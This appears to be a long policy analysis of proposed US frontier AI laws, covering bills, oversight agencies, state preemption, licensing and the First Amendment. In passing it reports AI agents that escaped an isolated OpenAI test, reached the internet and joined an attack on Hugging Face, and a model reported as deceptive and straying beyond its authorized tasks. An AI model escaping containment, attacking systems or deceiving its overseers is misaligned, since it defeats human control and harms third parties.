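No published standard told Anthropic how serious a jailbreak had to be. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, a test that every current model would fail. After the ban, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools;
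- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily someone else could discover it.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first two points, because weaker models could do the same work and the technique opened up only a narrow behavior. It might score high on effort, since the user apparently only had to ask the model to examine some code. A scale like this would have given both sides something specific to argue about on June 12. But companies that sell models are writing the scale, so officials should themselves set the score that justifies a shutdown.

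Appeal was the weakest part of the process. The letter had no end date, and the department did not have to publish its evidence. Export regulations let a company appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS, but Lutnick had signed this letter himself, so the under secretary would have been reviewing his own boss's decision. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most of the department's decisions from the ordinary court review that other agencies face, which left Legion to argue that Lutnick had no power to issue the letter. Under S. 5616, appeals would also have ended with the Secretary of Commerce, but the bill would have set a deadline and required officials to give reasons.

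## What has Congress proposed, and which agency would be in charge?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law against Anthropic in June 2026 because Congress had never given any official direct power to stop a dangerous model. Members of both parties have since proposed creating that power, but they disagree about who should hold it and whether states may keep their own rules.

The most detailed proposals come from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On June 4 they released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a narrower bill that covers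 only frontier models. Trahan proposed revisions in November, so the July text is unlikely to be final.

| Proposal | Coverage | Testing | Power to block a model | Penalties | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for larger companies | Developers assess their own models; private verifiers check the largest companies | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Up to $1 million a day; for defying an order, up to $10 million a day and ten years in prison | Displaces state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
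| S. 2938 (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Energy Department, before release | A developer that skips the tests may not release its model | At least $1 million a day | No preemption |
| Shutdown bill (Lieu and Moran) | CISA would decide | None; developers must be able to shut their models down | Department of Homeland Security, in certain emergencies | Up to $2 million a day for having no shutdown mechanism; up to $20 million a day for defying an order | No preemption reported |
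| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | Models with the most advanced capabilities | In dispute | The government, though a company could challenge it in federal court | Not public | Overrides state AI laws |
| Principles (Cantwell) | Frontier models under standards from NIST | Government and outside groups, continuously | Undecided | Undecided; possibly civil or criminal | Opposes preemption if the federal standard is weak |

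### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold from the senators' 2024 plan but adds together the computing power for initial training and for later changes to the model. This fixes an ambiguity in the reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024. A developer's duties then depend on its size over the previous three years, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

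- Every frontier developer would publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks by the time it releases the model, and would tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, would also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. An outside auditor would check each year that it was following the plan.
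- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also hire a private verifier, licensed by Commerce, to judge whether its safety measures were good enough.

Under the revenue condition, a laboratory that had spent $8 billion but had nothing to sell would be in the lowest group. It would not need a published plan for protecting its weights, even though they might be as valuable to a foreign spy as those of a company with millions of customers.

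A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The reverse would be better, because as training methods improve, developers will eventually be able to train dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and only Congress could then bring those models under the act.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition covers models that help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons. Unlike the 2024 bill, the act also covers models that commit serious crimes with no meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developers' control.

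Under this act, information that anyone could find elsewhere doesn't count toward the risk, unless the other source is also an AI model. Anthropic's main defense of Fable was that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws, so that defense might not have helped.

Verifiers would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and this is the weakest part of the bill. Suppose Alder, the invented company from earlier sections, has a model that would bring $50 billion in benefits over a year, with a 1 percent chance that someone would use it in an attack that kills 10,000 people. If the verifier values each life at $13 million, roughly what federal agencies use, the expected loss is:

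0.01 × 10,000 × $13 million = $1.3 billion

The model passes easily, although few people would accept a one in a hundred chance of 10,000 deaths. It would pass even if Alder could remove most of the danger with a cheap filter, because the test doesn't require developers to take reasonable precautions. Regulations could add that requirement, but putting it in the statute would be safer.

### The emergency power

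The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Developers would not need approval before releasing a model.

The act defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as one that is present or impending. This is a lower bar than the word suggests, because a catastrophic risk is only a chance of harm. Read literally, the definition covers a risk that exists now even if the attack could be years away. A Secretary could apply that reading to almost any highly capable model with unreliable safeguards. Developers would argue that "imminent" must mean more than this, and Congress could settle the point by rewriting one sentence.

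These rules would have made Lutnick's June letter much more precise. He would have had to describe the danger in reasonable detail, explain any fix that would remove it, and set conditions for lifting the order. He could have restricted only Fable's security-related answers. Congress would have received a copy within three days.

But Anthropic would still have had trouble getting a judge to review the order. The Secretary could start with a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days and, in urgent cases, needs no advance notice. The company could request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, but the Secretary or an officer he chose would run the hearing and decide the result. Unless the company raised a constitutional claim, no court could review the order until the Secretary replaced it with a final one. The June ban lasted 18 days, so under the FRONTIER Act it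 could also have begun and ended without a court ruling.

The act would also make emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This appears to rule out another letter like Lutnick's, unless he gave a different reason. He could cite concern about foreign military intelligence services, one of the grounds he gave in June, and argue that export law still applied.

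The fine for defying an order is large enough to matter. A company with $5 billion in revenue over three years takes in about $4.6 million a day, less than half the maximum daily fine. The $1 million fine for breaking the ordinary rules would worry Alder but not a company the size of Google.

### Testing by the government, or a switch to turn models off

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want the government to test the most powerful AI models. In September 2026 they pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their bill, which *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) identifies as S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. The bill would require developers to submit these models to a new Energy Department program before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress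 would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

S. 2938 sets no pass mark, so Congress would get test results before deciding how to act on them. The program would last seven years, and the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. Gathering evidence first is sensible, but the bill requires too much of the testers. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the bill's list of harms includes serious damage to labor markets and civil liberties. In a few days, a laboratory can measure whether a model writes working attack code, but it has no comparable test for the model's effect on wages.

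Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a shutdown bill in July, days after news that an OpenAI model had escaped a test and hacked another AI company. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. The bill would add little to the technical abilities of a company like Anthropic, which turned off two models within hours in June, but it would give the government clear legal authority to order a shutdown.

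In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block some models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators were still arguing in September about how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz later called for "independent judges".

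Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, is not part of those talks. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes her own principles, which she published in October. Under them, NIST would write safety standards, including for open-source models, and both government and outside testers would examine models continuously.

### Commerce, Energy or a new agency?

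Under the senators' 2024 framework, the overseer could be the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or an interagency committee modeled on CFIUS, which reviews foreign investments. Most current proposals would put Commerce or Energy in charge.

The Energy Department has the better scientists for weapons questions. Its laboratories designed the country's nuclear weapons, run some of the world's fastest supercomputers and employ biologists and chemists. They can also handle classified information, and a good test of whether a model can help design a bomb requires classified questions and answers. CAISI could not easily write that test in an ordinary Commerce Department office.

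CAISI knows more about the models. It has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI for longer than any other civilian agency. Its staff understand jailbreaks and know how much a model's score can change when testers give it better tools, which a weapons scientist would need time to learn.

One of Cantwell's aides suggested a sensible division of labor to Roll Call: tests for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while outside groups could test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape a test environment.

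Secrecy also has drawbacks. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Trahan defended giving the job to Commerce because it would put AI safety "out in the open where the public can see it". The unpublished framework under Order 14409 is an example of the secrecy that worries her. A CFIUS-style committee would probably be even less open, because federal law keeps what companies tell CFIUS confidential, and CFIUS rarely explains its decisions in public.

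Money and staff are harder problems. In 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute that became CAISI. If an experienced specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for about 33 people, with nothing left for computing time. Even $50 million would be tiny compared with the $10 billion a company must spend over three years to count as a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act. The White House's reported plan to move three senior officials out of CAISI would make the staff shortage worse.

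CAISI also needs a firmer legal basis, because a commerce secretary created it and a later one could abolish it. The Great American AI Act draft would write the center into law and have the Secretary of Commerce appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Secretary would also appoint the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary. S. 5616, the 2024 bill, would have required the Senate to confirm the head of the new office, giving that official a little more freedom to disagree with the Secretary.

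None of the existing departments is very independent. Commerce promotes American exports, and its Secretary both issued the June letter and announced the approval that ended it. The Energy Department wants to use AI companies' models in its own research. One of its predecessors, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because those roles conflicted.

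A new agency could avoid such conflicts, but it would start without staff, secure laboratories or experience. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a year to open after Congress created it in 2010, and an AI agency would need longer to build classified testing facilities. Its leaders might not stay independent either. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several independent agencies while their lawsuits continued.

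The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers to make up for the government's lack of staff. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that no independent market for this work exists yet, so the government should do it first and hand it over gradually. This objection is strong because probably fewer than ten companies are large enough to need a verifier, and losing one as a client could cost a verifier a large share of its income. The act would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the main penalty for careless work would be losing their license.

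Companies are also trying to influence these choices. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress. The company knows far more about frontier models than most congressional staff, but it has an obvious stake in who examines its models.

On balance, the Commerce Department is the best agency to run routine testing, provided that Congress pays for it and lets the Energy Department's laboratories run the classified tests. A committee like CFIUS would be more useful for deciding whether to block a model, since several departments would have to agree on the danger. It would be a poor choice for testing, which needs a permanent technical staff.

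### State laws and preemption

Three states have already passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

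New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. Illinois has since enacted a third law, SB 315.

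*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes so quickly. So the dispute is more about who should impose these duties than about the duties themselves.

President Trump has tried to remove state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. In the same order, he directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. But an executive order can't displace a state law by itself, so California can keep enforcing SB 53 unless a court or Congress stops it.

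The Great American AI Act draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It would have overridden the three frontier laws and a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought the draft was the best federal plan so far for frontier safety. But Bullock (2026) judged in *Congress Should Do Something* that it would do more harm than good as written because it preempted so much state law.

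Obernolte and Trahan then narrowed the provision. The FRONTIER Act would displace state rules for developers in only three areas, all limited to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, this change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objects to the preemption and points out that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*). California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because they don't clearly fall into any of the three areas.

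The July version of the Obernolte–Trahan bill sets no end date for its preemption of state laws. Roll Call reported in September that preemption would last three years, but that limit was in the June draft. The July bill doesn't delay the start of preemption either, although it would give large developers up to a year to publish their first federal safety plans. California might therefore have to stop enforcing its rules months before the federal ones replaced them.

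The wording also leaves unclear whether existing state laws are covered. States could not "adopt or enforce" a rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers. The sponsors say they are targeting the laws in California, New York and Illinois, but a state could argue that duties already in force are not new.

Developers argue that a model is one national product and should have one set of rules. The burden of today's differences between state rules is easy to exaggerate, since a company could use largely the same safety plan in California and New York and follow the shorter of the two reporting deadlines. The burden would grow if twenty states wrote their own tests, especially if a model could pass in one state and fail in another. The developers' opponents reply that Congress has discussed frontier AI for years without passing a safety law, while states have acted.

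Both sides have a point, but they usually understate how much the timing of preemption matters. One federal rule on catastrophic risk would be better than fifty state rules if it is at least as strict as the state laws and already in force when they end. Congress could start preemption on the day the federal duties begin. State attorneys general would keep some role under the FRONTIER Act, since they could choose to receive safety reports and could sue developers that break the federal rules.

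### Congress in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The FRONTIER Act, S. 2938 and the Lieu–Moran bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless they pass before then.

Democrats then take control of Congress, which should help supporters of compulsory testing. Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee again and has promised to develop her principles into one or more bipartisan bills. Lieu has proposed a House select committee on AI to his party's leaders. But Democrats disagree among themselves about preemption, and they will also need Republican votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60.

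They will also need President Trump's support, unless two thirds of both chambers vote to override his veto. In September he called warnings about AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But he has wanted to override state AI laws for at least a year, and only Congress can do that reliably. Democrats may therefore be able to offer him preemption of those laws in exchange for federal testing.

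## Should releasing a frontier model require government approval?

Most of the bills in Congress do not go as far as requiring a license, and the FRONTIER Act would let a developer release a model without the government's approval. An approval rule would instead keep a model off the market until the government agreed to its release.

Sam Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that OpenAI supported licensing requirements with risk assessments before deployment. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, also called for licenses. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) cites both in a detailed plan for approving frontier models. OpenAI has since become more cautious about government approval. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) notes that OpenAI's latest proposal would not let an outside evaluator block a release. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later,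 would give the government that power.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Lawsuits and fines come after the harm, which is good enough when a company can recall its product and pay the victims, but nobody can recall published weights and no payment makes up for an epidemic. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) centered an early case for licensing on this problem, arguing that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model are unreliable, and models spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on public websites.

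The best reply to the argument from irreversible harm is that delay can also do permanent harm. If a model would help researchers find a cancer drug three months sooner, the patients who die in those months can't be compensated either. But approval would delay only the newest model, and researchers could keep using the previous one. The argument therefore still holds for published weights, unless an equally capable model is already public. It is weaker for a hosted model, which the developer can shut off, although an attacker would keep any instructions already obtained.

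Developers also don't bear the full cost of a disaster. Suppose that Alder, the invented company from earlier sections, is worth $50 billion, and that its new model has a 1 percent chance of leading to an attack that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss to society is $10 billion. Alder can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is at most:

0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million

If a three-month delay would remove the danger but cost Alder $2 billion in sales, Alder would do better to release the model at once.

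Even the leading companies, which are no longer so small, might not pay for a trillion-dollar disaster. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so in principle it could cover most of the damage. But its value would collapse after such an attack, and a court might not hold it responsible. The same argument counts against exempting small developers, because a small company with a very capable model has the least to lose.

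The last argument is that competition discourages caution. Two developers might both prefer to spend another month on safeguards, but the one that waits alone loses customers. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), the industry now admits this openly. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies called for an international capacity to pace AI development. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed coordinated checkpoints in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan the same day.

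A legal approval requirement would bind all American developers, so none of them would lose ground to the others by waiting. But they could lose ground to Chinese developers, whom the requirement would not bind. This limits how long approval can take before the loss becomes serious, though it doesn't defeat the argument for requiring approval.

### What Amodei proposes

Amodei came fairly late to the view that the government should be able to block a model's release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, he explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and laws written then might have created pointless work while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities convinced him that disclosure was no longer enough.

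His plan would require qualified outsiders to test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release, but only because of these dangers and with protections against political favoritism.

Amodei compares his plan to aviation regulation, but it is looser than the comparison implies. The Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers. Amodei would require developers to test a model and would let the government block its release. He doesn't specify whether a developer may release the model while officials have the results but haven't decided. If the developer must wait, the plan is a licensing system. Otherwise, it only gives the government a power to prohibit release, as the senators'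 2024 bill would have done.

### Can officials judge a model?

Regulators may not know enough to decide whether a model should be released. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that regulators without expertise would depend on the companies they regulate, and that premature rules could lock in the wrong requirements. They thought licenses were justified only for the highest-risk activities and might be excessive for the models that existed then.

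Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need, and says Anthropic has had similar trouble with its own voluntary safety policy. When the company commits to a fixed list of requirements, he expects 95 percent of the effort to go to the ones that matter little. If the developer can't predict which precautions will matter, a government office will have even more difficulty doing so.

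Even a fairly good test can produce mostly bad refusals when dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 20 models in 1,000 are too dangerous to release. A test catches 80 percent of those and wrongly fails 10 percent of the safe ones:

- dangerous models that fail: 0.8 × 20 = 16
- safe models that fail: 0.1 × 980 = 98

Only 16 of the 114 failures (14 percent) are correct, so an office that blocked every model that failed would be wrong in about six of every seven cases.

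The best reply is that a failure should lead to closer examination or conditions on the release, not an automatic ban. Officials also know some things that developers don't. A weapons laboratory can tell whether an answer would help someone build a bomb, and an intelligence agency may know who is trying to build one. This reply works if officials judge only a few specific dangers, but not if a license depends on whether a model is good for society, because no office has the knowledge to decide that.

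### Political favor

An official who can refuse a license can use that power to reward friends and punish critics. The administration's treatment of Anthropic in June is the obvious example. Rozenshtein describes the Commerce Department's letter as an order that followed no standard, relied on disputed facts and personality conflicts, and targeted a company already fighting the Pentagon in court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects that the government restricted one company's models but left others with similar abilities under a voluntary system. EFF wrongly calls the letter an executive order, but its complaint about unequal treatment doesn't depend on that.

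Supporters of a statute can reply that all this happened without one. A law with published standards and court review would have restrained officials more than the export rules did. Perez quotes Anthropic itself as accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The reply is correct but incomplete, because licensing tempts officials to play favorites through delay. An official using an emergency power has to act publicly or at least write a letter, but he can misuse a licensing power just by delaying one developer's application while a rival's goes through. A strict deadline, after which the developer may release the model unless the government has gone to court, would remove most of this power to delay. Without such a deadline, the objection is strong enough to defeat a licensing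 bill.

### Capture by large companies

David Sacks, the former AI czar, accuses Anthropic of using fear to win rules that only it can easily follow (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). He compares an approval agency to the DMV, the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. He predicts long waits for testing and a handicap in competing with China.

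Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors, usually by exempting developers with little revenue or low training costs. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. That comparison doesn't help much, because a restaurant is cheap to open and the dispute is about a market with perhaps ten companies.

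A better answer to the worry about queues is that few companies would need approval. A DMV office serves a whole city, but an AI office would review a few dozen important models a year, and CAISI already has experience with dozens. The objection that the industry could capture the office is harder to dismiss. Exemptions protect a start-up only until its model can compete with the leaders' models. The start-up then needs approval from an office whose staff have spent years working with its rivals. *Frontier AI Regulation* warns that regulation can strengthen established companies, even though several of its writers worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. It suggests waiting periods before officials join the industry, rotating staff between jobs, and consulting a wide range of interest groups. These measures would reduce the risk of capture but not remove it.

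### Defenders who have to wait

A model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. If an approval requirement keeps it from everyone, hospitals and banks can't use it to repair their software, while attackers turn to foreign or older models. EFF made this argument against the June order, citing an open letter from cybersecurity experts.

Staged release, as with Mythos, would address most of the concern about delayed access, because an approval law could let selected defenders use a model while the review continued. But other defenders could still be left out, which matters more the longer the review lasts. A large bank would get onto the list of trusted partners, while the two volunteers who maintain free software the bank uses might not, and neither might a small-town hospital.

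### Is publishing a model a form of speech?

Under the First Amendment, courts are most hostile to prior restraints, which stop people from speaking instead of punishing them afterward. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) reviews the main cases. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court treated preventing such restraints as the amendment's chief purpose. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost. The best-known test from that case comes from Justice Potter Stewart, who asked whether publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

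The government has won at least one such case. In 1979 a district judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

A license is a milder restraint than a ban. Mark and Scher explain that courts accept a licensing system for speech if it has four safeguards:

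- clear standards for granting or refusing a license;
- a prompt decision;
- access to a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

If the system is neutral about what people say, it may not need all of these.

Whether any of this applies to a model depends partly on whether its weights count as speech. The nearest precedents are about encryption. In the 1990s the government required an export license to publish encryption software, and Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, sued to publish his own program. In 1999 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled for him because cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas to one another. But the court withdrew that opinion for a rehearing that never happened, so it isn't binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that source code was protected, though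 the government could still regulate it for important enough reasons. A year later the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are on the unprotected side of this line because they are billions of numbers that instruct a machine, and even an expert can't read an idea in them. Mark and Scher agree, and compare weights to object code, the version of a program that machines run. But they overstate the Ninth Circuit's position when they claim it refused to protect object code, since the court expressed no opinion on it.

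A February 2026 Third Circuit ruling strengthens Rozenshtein's position. The case concerned a New Jersey law against distributing files for 3D-printed guns to people without a manufacturer's license. The court held that anyone who claims First Amendment protection for code must show that the particular use of it communicates ideas, and that purely functional code isn't covered. Under that test, a developer claiming protection for publishing model weights, which are a very large set of numbers, would have to show that publishing them communicates ideas.

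The law may still change. Defense Distributed (2026), the company that wants to share the gun files, has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case and argues that the appeals courts disagree. In September the justices told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

Critics of approval have a better argument when they appeal to users' rights. Rozenshtein concedes that the government couldn't ban a video game just because nobody can read its object code, and that people may have a similar right to use a model. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person writes with a model's help, as an amplified form of that person's speech. Dean W. Ball, a policy analyst quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, urges opponents of the June order to base their cases on the claim that creating and using AI is expression,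 because the slogan "code is speech" won't be enough.

A narrow approval law could probably survive even this. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that either of the two groups in the case was about to attack the United States. Stopping a model from helping with biological weapons is at least as serious a purpose. Mark and Scher conclude that courts would probably permit approval, and they seem right if Congress includes the four safeguards and confines the tests to dangerous abilities. Courts would be much more likely to strike down a license that depended on whether a model spread misinformation, so the senators' decision to exclude that subject in 2024 was legally wise as well as politically convenient.

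### What else could stop the harm?

Requiring approval is worth its drawbacks only if it would prevent misuse that other tools would miss. The following cases help compare approval with those tools. In 2025, a Chinese state group used Claude to break into organizations' networks. In a hypothetical case, a developer called Alder is about to publish the weights of a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

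The last happened in July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and got onto the open internet. According to Perez, 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This wasn't misuse, but it shows that controls on release can't prevent incidents during internal testing.

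The entries in the table are judgments.

| Tool | The 2025 espionage campaign | Alder's dangerous weights | The July 2026 breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Probably not, because ordinary models would have passed | Yes, if the tests found the danger | No, because it happened during testing |
| Liability | Might have led to better monitoring | Only if the threat of lawsuits worried Alder enough | Might have led to better containment |
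| Transparency with audits | Unlikely | Could warn the government, but not stop Alder | Possibly, if an auditor had inspected the test setup |
| Voluntary restraint | Only through better safeguards | Only if Alder chose it | Yes, but OpenAI took stricter precautions only afterward |
| Court-ordered block | No | Yes, if the government knew in time | No |
| Powers used after release | Could have forced better safeguards afterward | No, because copies would remain | No, though officials could punish the company |

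Approval is therefore most useful for the fairly small group of releases that no one can reverse. It would have done little to prevent the misuse that Anthropic has documented.

#### Liability

Under liability law, victims can sue the developer, but they would usually have to prove that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss. Causation is harder to prove, because a criminal chose to commit the attack and might have used another model. The First Amendment doesn't completely bar such suits, since the Third Circuit remarked that it doesn't fully protect manufacturers whose products cause damage because of defective code.

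Lawsuits work best for harms that are common and small enough for the developer to pay for. If the customers of a hacked software company could sue the developer whose model the criminals used, the developer would have a good reason to detect stolen API keys sooner. Liability works less well for a mass attack because, as in the Alder calculation, a company can't pay more than it has. Compulsory insurance would raise that limit, but no insurer is likely to cover a trillion dollars.

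#### Transparency and audits

A disclosure law makes it harder for a developer to hide a danger, and an auditor can check whether the company keeps its promises. But neither can make a developer delay a release once it has disclosed the danger. Disclosure laws also don't fully avoid the free speech problem. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) points out that they may violate the First Amendment too, and that California is an early test.

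#### Voluntary restraint

In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI acted without a government order, which is evidence that a developer's own rules can keep a model from being released.

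The evidence has limits, though. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the sacrifice was short. The reported problems concerned the model's own behavior and would also have annoyed paying customers. A developer has less commercial reason to hold back a model that works well for its customers but would also help a terrorist. OpenAI had also just been through the July breakout, after which it paused some training for two weeks. Voluntary restraint depends on the company's priorities at the time and does not restrain competitors with different ones. Companies that agree to slow down together risk violating antitrust law.

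#### Powers used after release

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Anthropic was reportedly earning $65 billion a year by August, and a fine of 3 percent of that would be almost $2 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act's ordinary fine of $1 million a day, a company would take more than five years to owe as much.

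The threat should improve developers' behavior both before and after release. The Commission can also demand changes to a hosted model once a danger appears, which a single approval at launch can't do, but it can't retrieve published weights. The Commission has also been slow so far. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that it planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. The escape at OpenAI had happened more than four months earlier. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests.

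Few other governments have even this much power. Perez surveyed 40 legal and policy documents on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven included a binding duty to stop a system. He also had two language models classify 1,213 cases of harm from AI, and in about 80 percent nobody had stopped the system. For agents, the main obstacle to stopping them was usually technical, so a legal power to order a shutdown may not be enough.

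Stopping a model after release also hurts people who have come to depend on it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that an order can withdraw a hosted model at any time without notice, and that the French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might vanish overnight. Refusing approval before release does less of this damage because nobody has built on the model yet, which is an underrated argument for early review.

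#### Blocks ordered by a court

Congress could instead require the government to persuade a judge before it can block a model. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a draft bill from Anthropic would let the government block a model only by proving in court that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft is weaker than what Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had asked for in June, and safety advocates criticized it.

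Courts can move quickly. Within hours, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order, which normally lasts up to 14 days. The judge can also examine classified evidence in private. In June, a judge would have wanted to see the evidence about the Fable jailbreak and might have issued a much narrower order or none.

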